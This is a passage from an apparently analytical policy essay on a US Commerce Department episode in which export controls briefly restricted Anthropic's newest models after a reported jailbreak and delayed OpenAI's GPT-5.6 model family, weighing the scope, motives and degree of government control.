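Several other features of the episode came from political or legal choices. The controls applied to foreigners because Commerce used export law. American criminals could have used the same jailbreak, but the letter did not require Anthropic to cut off its American customers.

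Commerce's choice of company is harder to judge. Other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could also reproduce the reported exploit, but Commerce restricted none of them. Officials may have feared that the same jailbreak would unlock abilities that only Mythos had, which would be a sound reason to treat Fable differently. However, the government had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February, when the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute makes retaliation a plausible motive but does not prove it.

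The delay to GPT-5.6 also covered more models than the inseparability of dangerous and general capabilities required. Terra and Luna were separate products from Sol, and OpenAI described Terra's performance as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. There was some reason to test both cheaper models, because they had improved at hacking. But a custodian with a narrow mandate could have judged each model separately instead of holding back the whole family.

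The framework left out open-weight models. Open models are harder to control than closed ones, so they would have been among the first it covered if capability alone had determined its scope. Leaving them out kept the review smaller and spared the companies that publish their weights, but it left a gap in the protection against hacking.

### The degree of control reached

The order's terms fall short of inspection as defined at the start, because developers choose whether to show their models to the government. In practice, the government briefly exercised a limited form of approval power. Anthropic needed a licence for 18 days to offer its two newest models to foreigners, and OpenAI consulted officials about individual customers for almost two weeks.

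The government required approval for access to finished models, but not for training them. Its controls did apply within Anthropic, however, where foreign staff were barred from using the models for two weeks. The government did not come close to being the only operator of the models, since both companies kept their weights and ran their own services.

The episode therefore supports only part of the collapse argument. A concern about one capability led to control over whole models, but only briefly and only at two companies. The threat of further controls is the part most likely to last. Commerce kept the power to reimpose them on Anthropic, and it could send another company a similar letter without waiting for Congress or for the NSA's test.
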